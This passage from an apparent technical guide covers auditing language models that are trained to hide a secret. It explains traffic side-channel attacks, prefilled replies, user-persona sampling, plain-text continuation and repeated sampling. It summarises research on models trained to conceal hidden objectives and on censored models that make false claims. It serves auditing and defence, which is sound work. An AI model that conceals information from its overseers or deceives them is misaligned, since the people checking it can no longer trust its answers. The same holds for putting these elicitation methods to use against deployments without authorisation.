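If the museum had put its catalogue in the system message instead of the weights, downloading the model wouldn't give anyone the catalogue. The weights would still be useful to an attacker who also had access to the museum's chat. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this combination in their PIN experiments, giving the attacker the lists of numbers, a copy of the model and the wording of the system message. The attacker puts each candidate PIN into the message, calculates how probable the observed lists would have been, and picks the PIN that makes them most probable. This worked much less well with the weights of a different model. A developer who builds a chatbot on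 a public model should therefore plan for chat users who also have the weights.

A third person may be able to see encrypted traffic but not the text or the weights. For example, someone on the museum's public Wi-Fi can record the traffic between another visitor's phone and the chat service.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Chat services usually stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model has produced it. Encryption hides the characters but not how many there are. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation for the usual encryption methods:

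$$\text{size of encrypted data} = \text{size of original data} + C$$

where C is a constant. If one packet carries "The" and the next carries " storeroom", the second is seven bytes longer, and it is still seven bytes longer after encryption. The eavesdropper sees a sequence of lengths that depends on the words.

The gaps between packets can also depend on the words. Some services speed up generation by guessing several tokens ahead and checking the guesses together. When the guesses are right, several tokens arrive in a burst. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed such bursts in traffic from DeepSeek's chatbot. They could count the tokens in each burst and work out each token's length.

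McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could use these patterns to recognise a conversation's topic. They chose the legality of money laundering, wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model, and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercially available models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, holding out 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

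The classifiers were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50% in this test. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Packet sizes provided most of the information, and classifiers using timing alone averaged only about 70%. Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%) were harder to attack.

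A real eavesdropper would be looking for much rarer conversations, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation for every 10,000 others. They report that for 17 models, an attacker could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms (100% precision).

The test was too small to establish that. For four models, the projected precision falls to 10.5% when the attacker tries to find half of the target conversations, and a single false alarm among about 2,300 background conversations would produce exactly this figure. A sample of that size with no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 13 per 10,000. At that rate, nearly every conversation the attacker flagged would be a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or call for a conservative reading. They also expect a determined attacker could do better than they did, because their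 classifiers kept improving with more data and they used only single questions.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried a broader task. They ran ten open models on their own server and used a classifier to sort conversations into six kinds, such as summarising, coding and logical puzzles. Using only the traffic from the model to the user, the classifier was right 67% of the time on prompts it hadn't seen, compared with 17% for guessing.

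In these experiments the secret is the user's topic, which nobody trained the model to hide. The museum's secret could leak in the same way if the text of the replies depends on it. For example, an eavesdropper could measure the length of the café replies without decrypting them.

Traffic could also reveal that a model has had extra training. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier could usually tell which of the ten models was running. Two of those models shared the same base, and one of the two had further training in scientific reasoning, but the classifier almost never missed either. Concealment training is usually a smaller change, so it may be harder to detect. Still, an auditor checking whether a service has replaced its model could start by examining the packets.

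### What providers have done about it

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, describes the method that OpenAI introduced and Microsoft's Azure service copied. The service adds a field called "obfuscation", containing random text of varying length, to each piece of the reply. Mistral's version calls the field "p".

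McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Random padding reduced the combined score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%, though it removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tried. Adding fake packets reduced the score from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

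Microsoft nevertheless considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer a practical one. That can be consistent with a score of 92.9%, because the test data contained nearly as many target conversations as background ones. A classifier that does well on that mixture can still produce too many false alarms to be useful when the topic is rare. The argument is weaker if the eavesdropper watches one person who returns to the same topic every day, since evidence from separate conversations adds up.

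Padding one feature also leaves the others available to an observer. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed packet sizes from their six-way task, accuracy fell by only 8 points, and when they removed timing, it fell by 7. They also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task. After they removed every size-based feature, the timing of the agents' requests was still enough to identify the task 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

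Much of the protection doesn't reach the user. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full protection in only one, the large vendors' own chat pages. A company that builds its own site usually gets the reply through a vendor's programming interface and passes it to the visitor's browser with standard web software. That software typically sends one token at a time, which removes any padding or grouping the vendor added. Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical questions with ten possible topics. They identified the topic 73% of the time from GPT-4o's programming interface, which groups tokens, and 92% of the time from a chatbot they built on it.

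The museum's website is probably this second kind. It could stop streaming and send each reply whole, which Microsoft also suggests to worried users. An eavesdropper could then no longer see the sequence of packet sizes, but could still see the total. In Pouryousef and colleagues' six-way task, guesses based on the reply's total volume alone were right 37% of the time.

### Why the list may be incomplete

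Kemmerer says his method increases confidence that engineers have found every channel, "although it does not guarantee it". The matrix contains only the attributes and operations that somebody entered. Following indirect reads adds marks to existing rows but can't create new rows.

His own example shows how rows go missing. The plain English description of the file system lets any number of programs have a file open. A real computer has limited memory, so the list of those programs might have a maximum size. One program could then fill the list, and another would notice the error when it tried to open the file. This channel appears only when somebody writes the code.

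Gligor reports that analysts of a real operating system, Secure Xenix, built a matrix for three internal variables from the reference manuals, then compared it with an automated analysis of the source code. Using the manuals alone, they had missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

The museum can do part of this check by reading the code that runs its model and sends the replies. It can't check how the secret affects the text this way, because nobody can read the model's weights like source code.

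If an observer learns more than the listed channels allow, the list is missing a channel. A recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes a demonstration in which someone typed "trojan horse" into one process and another process typed the same words a little later, with an occasional X where a letter had gone wrong. The writer concluded that any resource two processes share is a channel if what one process does changes the result the other sees.

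The museum can look for the same sign by removing the channels it knows about. It could ask its copy model and its original model the same questions, then replace every reply with one fixed text just before sending. The words and packet sizes would then be identical. If a classifier trained on the recorded traffic could still tell the two models apart, the secret would be getting out through another channel, such as the delay before each packet.

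The recording has to be detailed enough for this to work. In Pouryousef and colleagues' data, the typical gap between packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds depending on the model. A log that rounded times to the nearest second would hide these differences, and the museum would wrongly conclude that its list was complete.

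## Testing other roles and prefilled replies

Three rows of the channel table require only control over the model's input text. A tester can write the start of the reply, have the model write the visitor's message, or drop the chat format and have the model continue plain text. In nearly all of the museum's training examples, a visitor asks about the painting and the assistant starts its reply evasively. Each of these tests takes the model out of that situation.

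### Why the first words matter

The probability of a whole reply is a product with one factor for each token:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid c,\, y_{<t})$$

Suppose that after training, the museum's model opens its answer with "The painting in Room 4 is a" once in 10,000 replies, and that the next word is then "copy" nine times in ten. A visitor who asks about the painting will see the full sentence about once in 11,000 conversations. A tester who prefills those seven words will see "copy" nine times in ten, because the prefill supplies the opening that the model rarely writes itself. Training could have made the sentence rare by lowering the probability of just one word in that opening, without changing the probability of "copy" after it.

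There is evidence that training does mostly change the early factors. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. They compared these models with counterparts that lacked the training, one token position at a time, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

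Here v runs over the vocabulary, and p and q are the two models' next-token distributions. The divergence is zero if the models agree. Suppose that concealment training moves the first word of the museum's reply from 70% "No", 5% "I" and 25% everything else to 1% "No", 98% "I" and 1% everything else. The divergence at that position is about 4.1 bits. If the same training moves "copy" from 92% to 90% after the seven prefilled words, the divergence there is about 0.004 bits.

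Qi and colleagues found this kind of pattern, with most of the divergence in the first few tokens, and they call such training shallow. They also made an untrained model about as safe as a trained one just by promoting refusals in its opening words. Their models refuse requests rather than keeping a particular fact secret, so applying the result to the museum is an inference. It seems reasonable, because the museum's approved replies also open with a refusal.

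Training can make the protection depend on more than a few words of refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment and a decision before it replies. The divergence spreads across the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades.

A tester can have the model write as the user, on the hypothesis that it conceals information mainly when writing as the assistant. This hypothesis comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and to conceal it. Cywiński and colleagues call the method based on it user persona sampling. The tester lets the assistant refuse, opens a new user message with words such as "Yes, it's:", and has the model finish the message. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) report in *Spilling the Beans* that prefilling the assistant's reply also worked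 on the hidden objective to some extent, recovering partial hints.

### Three kinds of model with known secrets

Cywiński and colleagues compared these methods with several others on models whose secrets they had chosen. Their Taboo models play a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. They trained one model for each of the words "gold", "moon" and "flag", using 300 conversations with hints and 150 in which the assistant declines to name the word. The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

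The Secret Side Constraint model receives an instruction with each question, such as to reply in Polish. The instruction is encoded in Base64, which anyone can reverse. The model was trained on about 43,000 examples to follow such instructions and on another 5,000 to keep them secret.

The User Gender models learned from answers that fit only one gender. For example, when a user asks how much iron they need, the answer is 18 mg a day in the female model's training data and 8 mg in the male model's. The team then used 400 two-choice questions to check that each model applied what it had learned. The models did about as well as the original model did when it was told the user's gender at the start of the question.

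The team measured each method by having a second, smaller model, the auditor, guess the secret. The auditor was Gemma 3 4B for Taboo and User Gender, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't decode Base64, for the side constraints. Using a weaker auditor imitates a likely future problem, in which people may have to check models more capable than any of their checking tools. The team told the auditor what kind of secret to look for and showed it one question, one reply and the output of one method. The auditor got one guess, except with the side constraints, where it got five and GPT-4 scored the best one for similarity to the real instruction.

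The table shows the results for direct questions meant to make the model reveal its secret. The last four rows show results from white-box tools that turn activations into words or short descriptions.

| Extra material for the auditor | Taboo | Side constraint | User Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Prefilled reply | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| User persona sampling | 7% | 97% | 98% |
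| Prefilled reply with noise added to the activations | 5% | 92% | 95% |
| Ordinary reply with noise added to the activations | 1% | 17% | 57% |
| Reply at high temperature | 2% | 23% | 60% |
| Reply after many examples of revealed secrets | 2% | 18% | 56% |
| Logit lens: likely next words midway through the model | 4% | 21% | 66% |
| Words most similar to the activations | 3% | 52% | 58% |
| Sparse autoencoder: descriptions of active features | 1% | 26% | 87% |
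| Sparse autoencoder: words most similar to those features | 3% | 42% | 61% |

The three columns use different scales. Random guessing scores 50% on User Gender and almost 0% on Taboo. The side constraint figures are average similarity scores, not success rates.

The User Gender column is the strongest evidence of a leak. The team averaged the results over the female and male models, so a prefill that always produced the same word would have scored 50%. A score of 95% means that one prefilled answer leaks at least 0.93 bits of a one-bit secret on Smith's measure, compared with 0.14 bits for the length of one café reply.

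The side constraint result is harder to interpret because anyone who can see the prompt can decode the instruction without the model's help, and Llama could already decode some Base64 before the team trained it. The 96% result shows that training a model not to decode something fails once somebody has written "This secret side constraint decodes to:" at the start of its reply. It is weaker evidence about secrets that the observer can't already see.

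### How much depends on the wording

How well a prefill works depends on its exact wording. The team tried ten prefills on the User Gender models, each announcing that the answer was coming. The best scored 88% on the validation questions, but five scored between 45% and 53%, about the same as guessing. One of those five began "I'll just state the answer about your gender". A tester who had tried only that one would have concluded that prefills don't work. For user persona sampling, the team tried every combination of ten assistant messages and ten user openings on Taboo and User Gender, and the choice of combination also mattered a great deal.

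The team knew the answers, so it could pick the wording that worked best. An auditor looking for an unknown secret can't do this, so they should probably expect lower scores than those above. The museum can choose wording this way, at least for its own painting. Prefills may also work less well on models whose concealment training included them, as in *AuditBench*. Cywiński and colleagues instead trained concealment on ordinary questions followed by refusals.

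Noise, high temperature and many-shot prompting all did little to draw out the hidden information. Many-shot prompting fills the context with invented conversations in which an assistant reveals secrets that a user asked it to keep. The team used a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, close to the context limit of the Taboo and User Gender models, and more examples might have worked better. High temperature made the User Gender models less coherent, and their output sometimes included clues such as gendered emojis. It also sometimes made the side constraint model follow the hidden instruction instead of answering the question, which let the auditor see the instruction's effect.

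### What the white-box tools found, and a correction

On direct questions, the best white-box tool raised the auditor's score from 50% to 87% on User Gender and from 13% to 52% on the side constraints. Prefills did better on both. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so its activations often don't contain the secret when it refuses.

The tools worked better on ordinary requests. A Taboo model has to use its secret word to answer "Hint me", and on such requests three of the four tools raised the auditor's success from 42% to about 85%. As a control, the team took the same readings from the original model, which had no secret word. The auditor's success then fell to between 9% and 30%, because the irrelevant words misled it. So the useful signal fairly clearly came from the secret.

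In an earlier draft of the paper, white-box tools did best on Taboo even for direct questions. The team had trained that draft's Taboo and User Gender models without any unrelated conversations, which biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the tools unrealistically effective on Taboo. For the revised version, the team added ten turns of unrelated chat for every turn about the secret, and none of the tools now gets above about 4% on Taboo's direct questions. A museum that trains a small practice model only on records about one painting can expect the same problem.

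The revised text still says that adding noise to the activations notably improves prefills on Taboo, but the reported score rises only from 4.3% to 4.7%.

### False confessions and how to catch them

Taboo also shows how a prefill can mislead an auditor. The team sampled 1,000 continuations of the "gold" model's best prefill, which ends "What I'm hiding is:". The model rarely refused, but it also rarely wrote "gold", and it often gave a wrong word, such as "secret". An auditor who didn't know the answer could have mistaken the wrong word for a true confession.

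The model revealed the secret word far more often when the team asked for it in another language and used the same English prefill. Asking in another language without the prefill had failed. Cywiński and colleagues suspect that the training had suppressed the English word "gold" in particular, but not its translations. If so, the prefill alone overcame the refusal but not the suppression of "gold", so the model gave a different answer.

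The wording of a prefill may make one answer likely even if the model has no secret. For example, any chat model trained on enough detective stories could continue "The painting in Room 4 is a" with "copy". To check for this, the tester should give the same prefill, with the same settings, to a reference model without the secret. If the reference model gives the same answer about as often, the answer is not evidence of a secret.

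The museum can improve on this by giving the prefill to both the copy model and the original. Suppose the copy model continues with "copy", apparently confessing, 80% of the time. If the original model also writes "copy" 75% of the time, a tester who relies on that word will identify the right model only 52.5% of the time, a leak of about 0.07 bits. If the original writes "copy" only 20% of the time, the tester will be right 80% of the time and the leak will be about 0.68 bits, even though the copy model's replies are the same.

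Cywiński and colleagues used the original model as a control only for the white-box tools. For the User Gender prefills, comparing the female and male models serves the same purpose. The side constraint prefills have no control to show how much the original Llama would have decoded by itself.

### Models that nobody built for the experiment

Researchers trained models to keep all these secrets. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied models that already concealed information. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, models from several Chinese developers refuse to answer, deflect or make false claims. They also sometimes answer correctly, which shows that the information is in their weights.

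The team generated 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. It used ten to tune the methods and 90 to test them. For each question, it listed facts from GPT-4.1 mini's answers, more than 1,500 facts in total, and had another model check them. It then sampled ten replies to each question. Gemini 3 Flash scored each reply's honesty from 0 to 100 and checked which facts the reply stated or contradicted.

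The prefills restated the question as the beginning of an answer and added no information. In the user's turn, the model continued a message that disputed the assistant's first answer, such as one beginning with "No,". For plain text, the team removed all chat markers. In the table, a fact counts as recovered if the ten replies stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: facts recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts recovered |
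|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43 | 69% | 17 | 26% |
| Prefilled reply | 53 | 77% | 23 | 37% |
| User's turn | 38 | 54% | 16 | 18% |
| Plain text | 63 | 85% | 35 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, question only | 94 | 98% | 94 | 98% |

Prefills helped, but far less than they had on the User Gender models. Part of the gap comes from the different scale, since a full answer about a historical event contains many facts and a gender is one word. The smaller Qwen model is also trained to reason before answering, and it keeps writing out its reasoning even when the tester closes the reasoning section immediately. Casademunt and colleagues say this makes prefills particularly ineffective.

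Having the models write the user's turn made things worse, although Marks, Treutlein and colleagues and Cywiński and colleagues had reported success with it. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words. The larger one tended to finish the user's message and then continue into the assistant's reply, which was still censored. The results may also differ because a user can be expected to know their own gender, while someone who has just asked what happened at an event probably doesn't know the answer. The same problem arises with the museum, because a typical visitor doesn't know that the painting is a copy.

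The smaller model's result on the user's turn also shows why one measure isn't enough. The share of its responses containing a false claim fell from 45% to 15%, but the share of true facts in an average response also fell, from 14% to 9%. The responses contained less information overall, so the drop in false claims alone doesn't show that the model became more honest.

### What plain text changes

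Continuing plain text worked best of the three methods, and it also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15 to 83, and Qwen3.5-397B's rose from 27 to 76. For MiniMax-M2.5, the share of facts recovered rose from 41% to 92%.

It's hard to say how much of this came from removing the chat markers. The models continued a text containing a transcript in which a "censored Chinese AI" dodges the question, followed by a statement that a more objective AI would have answered differently and the label "Unbiased AI:". This gives the model a new character to write and a strong hint about what that character is like. The completions were also longer than the other methods' replies, which leaves room for more facts. Casademunt and colleagues think the new character matters, noting that the models often still wrote false claims but attributed them to the censored AI.

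To separate these effects, a tester could run the same transcript inside the normal chat format, and also run a neutral piece of plain text. For the museum, the neutral text might be a catalogue entry that breaks off just before the description of the painting. The reference model should get the same text, because the words "Unbiased AI" could make any model answer more critically. Casademunt and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the plain questions. Purely invented answers are unlikely to score well against their list of checked facts, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such list.

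Two other results suggest that this censorship is easy to disturb. Putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions into the context raised Qwen3-32B's honesty score to 66. Random chat also helped, so much of the gain may come from having a long conversation in the context. Fine-tuning the smaller model on honest replies about unrelated subjects raised the share of facts it revealed from 26% to 73%.

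Casademunt and colleagues also tested the model as a judge. They showed it one of its own answers as if another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on truthful and untruthful answers, which is 50% for guessing. Qwen3-32B scored 86%, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 92% on the same answers. When asked directly whether its last response had been inaccurate, Qwen3-32B scored 75%. The smaller model scored 83% as a judge but only 34% when asked to confess, which is worse than guessing. So a model that doesn't confess to a false answer may still identify it as false when the answer is presented as another model's.

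### When a model rejects the prefill

A failed prefill doesn't show that a model has no secret, because some models resist continuing from text they didn't write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven rewordings. Then they inserted text arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply or as a complete earlier reply.

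With inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its original preference or hedged 49% of the time. When the team asked it afterwards whether somebody else had written part of its text, it detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, with no false positives. More thorough questioning raised the detection rate for inserted reasoning to 95%.

Whether a model noticed a prefill was nearly unrelated to whether it resisted it. An unfamiliar writing style mainly made models more likely to notice the prefill, while a conflict with their usual preference mainly made them more likely to return to that preference. A tester can therefore avoid some suspicion by writing prefills in the model's own style, but the model may still resist them. In a transcript of seriously harmful behaviour, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the inserted messages. Wang and colleagues had no genuine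 examples of the model behaving that way, so they couldn't measure false alarms in that test.

A model trained to conceal a secret may react differently from one that prefers one kind of game. Still, the museum's testers should read past the first word of each continuation. The model might write "copy" and then take it back, or write "masterpiece" and change the subject. If the copy model takes back its answer more often than the original model, the retractions leak information about the painting.

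### What a provider can withhold

A provider that runs the model on its own computers can refuse these inputs. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents prefill as a feature, but its newer models no longer accept it. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a prefill returns an error on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which launched in June 2026. Prefills that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 can also fail on Haiku 5.5, released in October. Several recent models also reject changes to the temperature. In late 2025, according to Li, Phuong and Tan, Anthropic's programming interface accepted prefilled replies and OpenAI's did not.

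This defends against an observer who has only the interface, because it leaves them fewer inputs to try. It doesn't change the weights, though, so anyone with wider access can still use the prefill.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer can still send a conversation that includes several assistant messages the developer wrote. Li, Phuong and Tan treat such invented earlier turns as a weaker version of the prefill attack. The 16 truthful answers that weakened the censorship in the censored models were also earlier turns in a conversation. Anthropic's newest models reject some edited histories, however. For example, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 fails if the developer changes an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that the model produced later in the conversation.

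Withholding prefills also prevents outside auditors who have only the public interface from running the test. They would need the provider to give them special access or to run the prefills for them, including the ones on a reference model.

None of this helps once the weights are public, because the museum can't make other people's software return an error. Someone with the weights doesn't need to know what to ask. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes giving open models little more than the marker that opens a user's message and letting them write the rest. The resulting text was much closer to the examples from the models' later training than one might expect. If the museum released its model, someone could use this method to generate thousands of messages from imaginary visitors. If many of these visitors asked whether the painting in Room 4 is the original, their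 questions would reveal which painting to investigate, even if the assistant refused to answer them all.

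## Testing repeated sampling, temperature and token probabilities

Without a prefill, the museum's model might reveal that the painting is a copy in only about one in 11,000 conversations. A tester who can't write prefills can ask the same question thousands of times, change how the software draws tokens, or read the token probabilities if the interface shows them.

### What temperature does

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and software turns the logits into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula, where z is a token's logit and T is the temperature:

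$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a visitor asks whether the painting is a copy. The reply can start only with "I", which opens a refusal, or "Yes", whose logit is 7 lower. Greedy decoding always picks "I". At temperature 1, "Yes" has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁷), or about 0.0009. Temperature 2 halves the logit gap to 3.5 and raises the probability to about 0.03.

A real vocabulary has many other tokens, and a high temperature makes them more likely too. If the example also included 100,000 irrelevant tokens, each 15 logits below "I", they would together have about 3% of the probability at temperature 1 and 98% at temperature 2. Nearly every reply at temperature 2 would then start with one of them, and the probability of "Yes" would fall to about 0.0005. "Yes" would be most likely at a temperature of about 1.3, where its probability would be 0.0023.

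*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes a sampling method for extracting memorised texts in which the temperature starts at 10 and falls to 1 over the first 20 tokens. The high starting temperature makes the model try many different openings, and the later temperature is too low to divert it from a memorised text it has begun.

Many interfaces also have a setting called top-p, which limits each draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the two-token example, "I" has a probability of 0.999 at temperature 1 and 0.97 at temperature 2. With top-p at 0.95, the software discards "Yes" at both temperatures, so the tester will never see it however often they ask.

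The tester should also check that the model applies the sampling settings. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature and top-p, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A tester who compared several temperatures with that model could wrongly conclude that temperature makes no difference.

### How repetition adds up

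If each reply reveals the secret with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent replies reveals it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each reply has a 0.001 chance of revealing the information, the chance that at least one reply reveals it is about 10% after 100 replies, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. If one reply in 11,000 reveals it, a visitor needs about 7,600 conversations to have an even chance of seeing it.

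The formula applies to one question at a time. Suppose a tester has ten questions, and the secret appears in 10% of replies to one of them and never in replies to the others. After 100 replies to each question, the first will almost certainly have produced a leak and the other nine won't have, so the average chance of a leak per question is about 10%. Putting the average leak rate of 1% into the formula gives 63%, which is far too high.

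### Measuring the worst of k replies

The most detailed experiments on repeated sampling use models trained with machine unlearning, which often works much like concealment training. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found that models with identical greedy answers could leak different amounts when sampled, but they measured the average leakage per reply.

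Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the most revealing of k replies instead:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\right]$$

Each S is a score from 0 to 1 for how well one reply matches the forgotten answer. If S can only be 0 or 1, leak@k for one question is the compounding formula above.

The obvious way to estimate it is to generate k replies and take the highest score. This is right on average but noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues generate a larger number of replies, n, and count the number c that leak. Their estimate is

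$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k replies that contain no leak. For graded scores, the estimate integrates the same calculation over every threshold. The estimate is right on average, and it is less noisy because it uses all n replies.

The test used 200 replies per question. If one of the 200 leaks, the estimated chance of at least one leak in 128 replies (k = 128) is 64%. If two leak, it is 87%, so the estimate for a single question is very rough. Averages over hundreds of questions are much steadier. In 25 repeats on one model, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.007.

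The team used three standard benchmarks:

- TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. The model learns about all of them and then has to forget 20, which are the subject of 400 questions. A classifier decides whether a reply implies the correct answer.
- MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC articles the model should forget. The score is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reply.
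- WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, here in biology. The team scored multiple-choice answers and also had another model judge free-text ones.

Among the unlearning methods, GradDiff lowers the probability of the forgotten answers while training on answers the model should keep. NPO uses a gentler penalty, measured against the original model's probabilities. SimNPO, BLUR-NPO and NPO+ENT are variants of NPO, and NPO+ENT also discourages varied output. RMU pushes the model's activations on the forgotten material in a random direction.

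The table shows leak@k on TOFU with temperature and top-p both set to 1. The retrained model is a control trained without data on the 20 authors, and RULE is the team's own remedy.

| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies | Score on authors to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% | 0.369 |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% | 0.382 |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 0.364 |
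| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% | 0.369 |
| NPO+ENT | 24.6% | 58.9% | 76.4% | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% | 0.377 |
| PMC | 1.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 0.235 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 0.397 |

An average over single replies would hide much of the effect of sampling. On questions where the NPO model does not give the forgotten answer under greedy decoding, 10.7% of sampled replies leak it. On questions where it does, the rate falls from 100% to 62.4%. These changes nearly cancel out, so the model gives the forgotten answer to 19% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled replies overall.

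On TOFU, top-p mattered more than temperature. With top-p at 0.2, leakage stayed nearly constant as k grew, even at temperature 1. With temperature at 0.2 and top-p at 1, leakage clearly rose with k. This makes sense because a top-p of 0.2 is the same as greedy decoding wherever the most probable token has at least a 20% chance. On MUSE-News, both settings mattered, but top-p again had more effect.

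On WMDP, the RMU model leaked more as the randomness increased. The NPO model leaked nothing in free text, but only because it wrote gibberish. The multiple-choice version is a poor test of repeated sampling, because guessing at random among four options gives a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. WMDP also had no retrained model for comparison.

### One early token

According to Reisizadeh and colleagues, many of the leaks happen because the rest of the answer becomes likely once the model produces one unlikely token. They asked an unlearned model 500 times how much a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland. The answer it should have forgotten is £45.50. After the pound sign, "4" had a probability of about 18%. Once the model had written "£45.5", the final "0" had a probability of about 86%. Repeated sampling can leak the answer by producing the unlikely early token,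 and a prefill can do the same by supplying it.

This example is weak evidence that the model retained the price. Only two of the 500 replies leaked, and the probabilities are averages over those two. Almost any model would write "0" after "£45.5", because prices usually have two decimal places. To measure how much the forgotten article contributes to these probabilities, a tester would have to compare them with the retrained model's.

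### When the control gives the secret too

The retrained model also produces "secret" answers. One MUSE question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The correct answer, 669, appears in the most revealing of the retrained model's 64 replies. In other examples, it correctly answers that hackers stole 100 gigabytes of data and that Vodafone wanted to cut 11,000 jobs. The model may have guessed these facts, or learned them from articles that stayed in its training data.

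The questions in TOFU are about invented authors, so guessing is the more likely explanation. Many questions, such as which genre an author writes in, have few plausible answers. With 128 tries per question, the retrained model answers about 62% of questions correctly at least once.

The useful number is therefore the difference from the control, which for NPO is about 12 percentage points at 128 replies. Models trained with BLUR-NPO or LoUK give the forgotten answers less often than the control does. The paper concludes that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but its TOFU counts don't show that any knowledge survived BLUR-NPO or LoUK.

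A lack of revealing replies does not show that the information is gone. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, argue that unlearning should make a model match one retrained without the forgotten data, not make the forgotten answers as rare as possible. This is close to noninterference, which a model can violate by giving an answer too rarely. Suppose the museum's original model says "copy" in about 5 of every 1,000 replies. If the copy model also says it 5 times in 1,000 replies, that reveals nothing. But a copy model that satisfied noninterference would have less than a 1% chance of never saying it in 1,000 replies, so its complete absence would be evidence that the two models differ.

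One control model isn't enough to detect small differences in loss. When Yang and Yeung retrained their controls, the loss on a forgotten fact often changed by several tenths of a nat (a unit of log-probability that uses the natural logarithm), and for about one fact in ten it changed by more than 0.93 nats. Differences smaller than these between an unlearned model and its control may be due to chance.

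### Training against sampled leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues blame the leaks on training with a fixed list of answers to forget, which misses paraphrases. RULE (Robust Unlearning under Leak@k) updates the list by taking a model that has already been through unlearning and sampling 20 replies to each question about the authors it should forget. It adds any leaking replies to the list and trains the model against them. It also collects good replies about the other authors so that the model keeps that knowledge. On TOFU, the team ran three rounds, which took about two hours in total.

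The result was the 4.1% in the table, and the model performed no worse on the authors it was meant to remember. PMC, which trains a model on its own preferred replies, reached 14.9%, but the model lost much more of its other knowledge.

RULE did worse on MUSE-News. Its leakage reached 0.68 at 128 replies, compared with 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, which RULE started from. With a single reply, RULE leaked slightly more than BLUR-NPO (0.15 against 0.12), and the score on the news it was meant to keep fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

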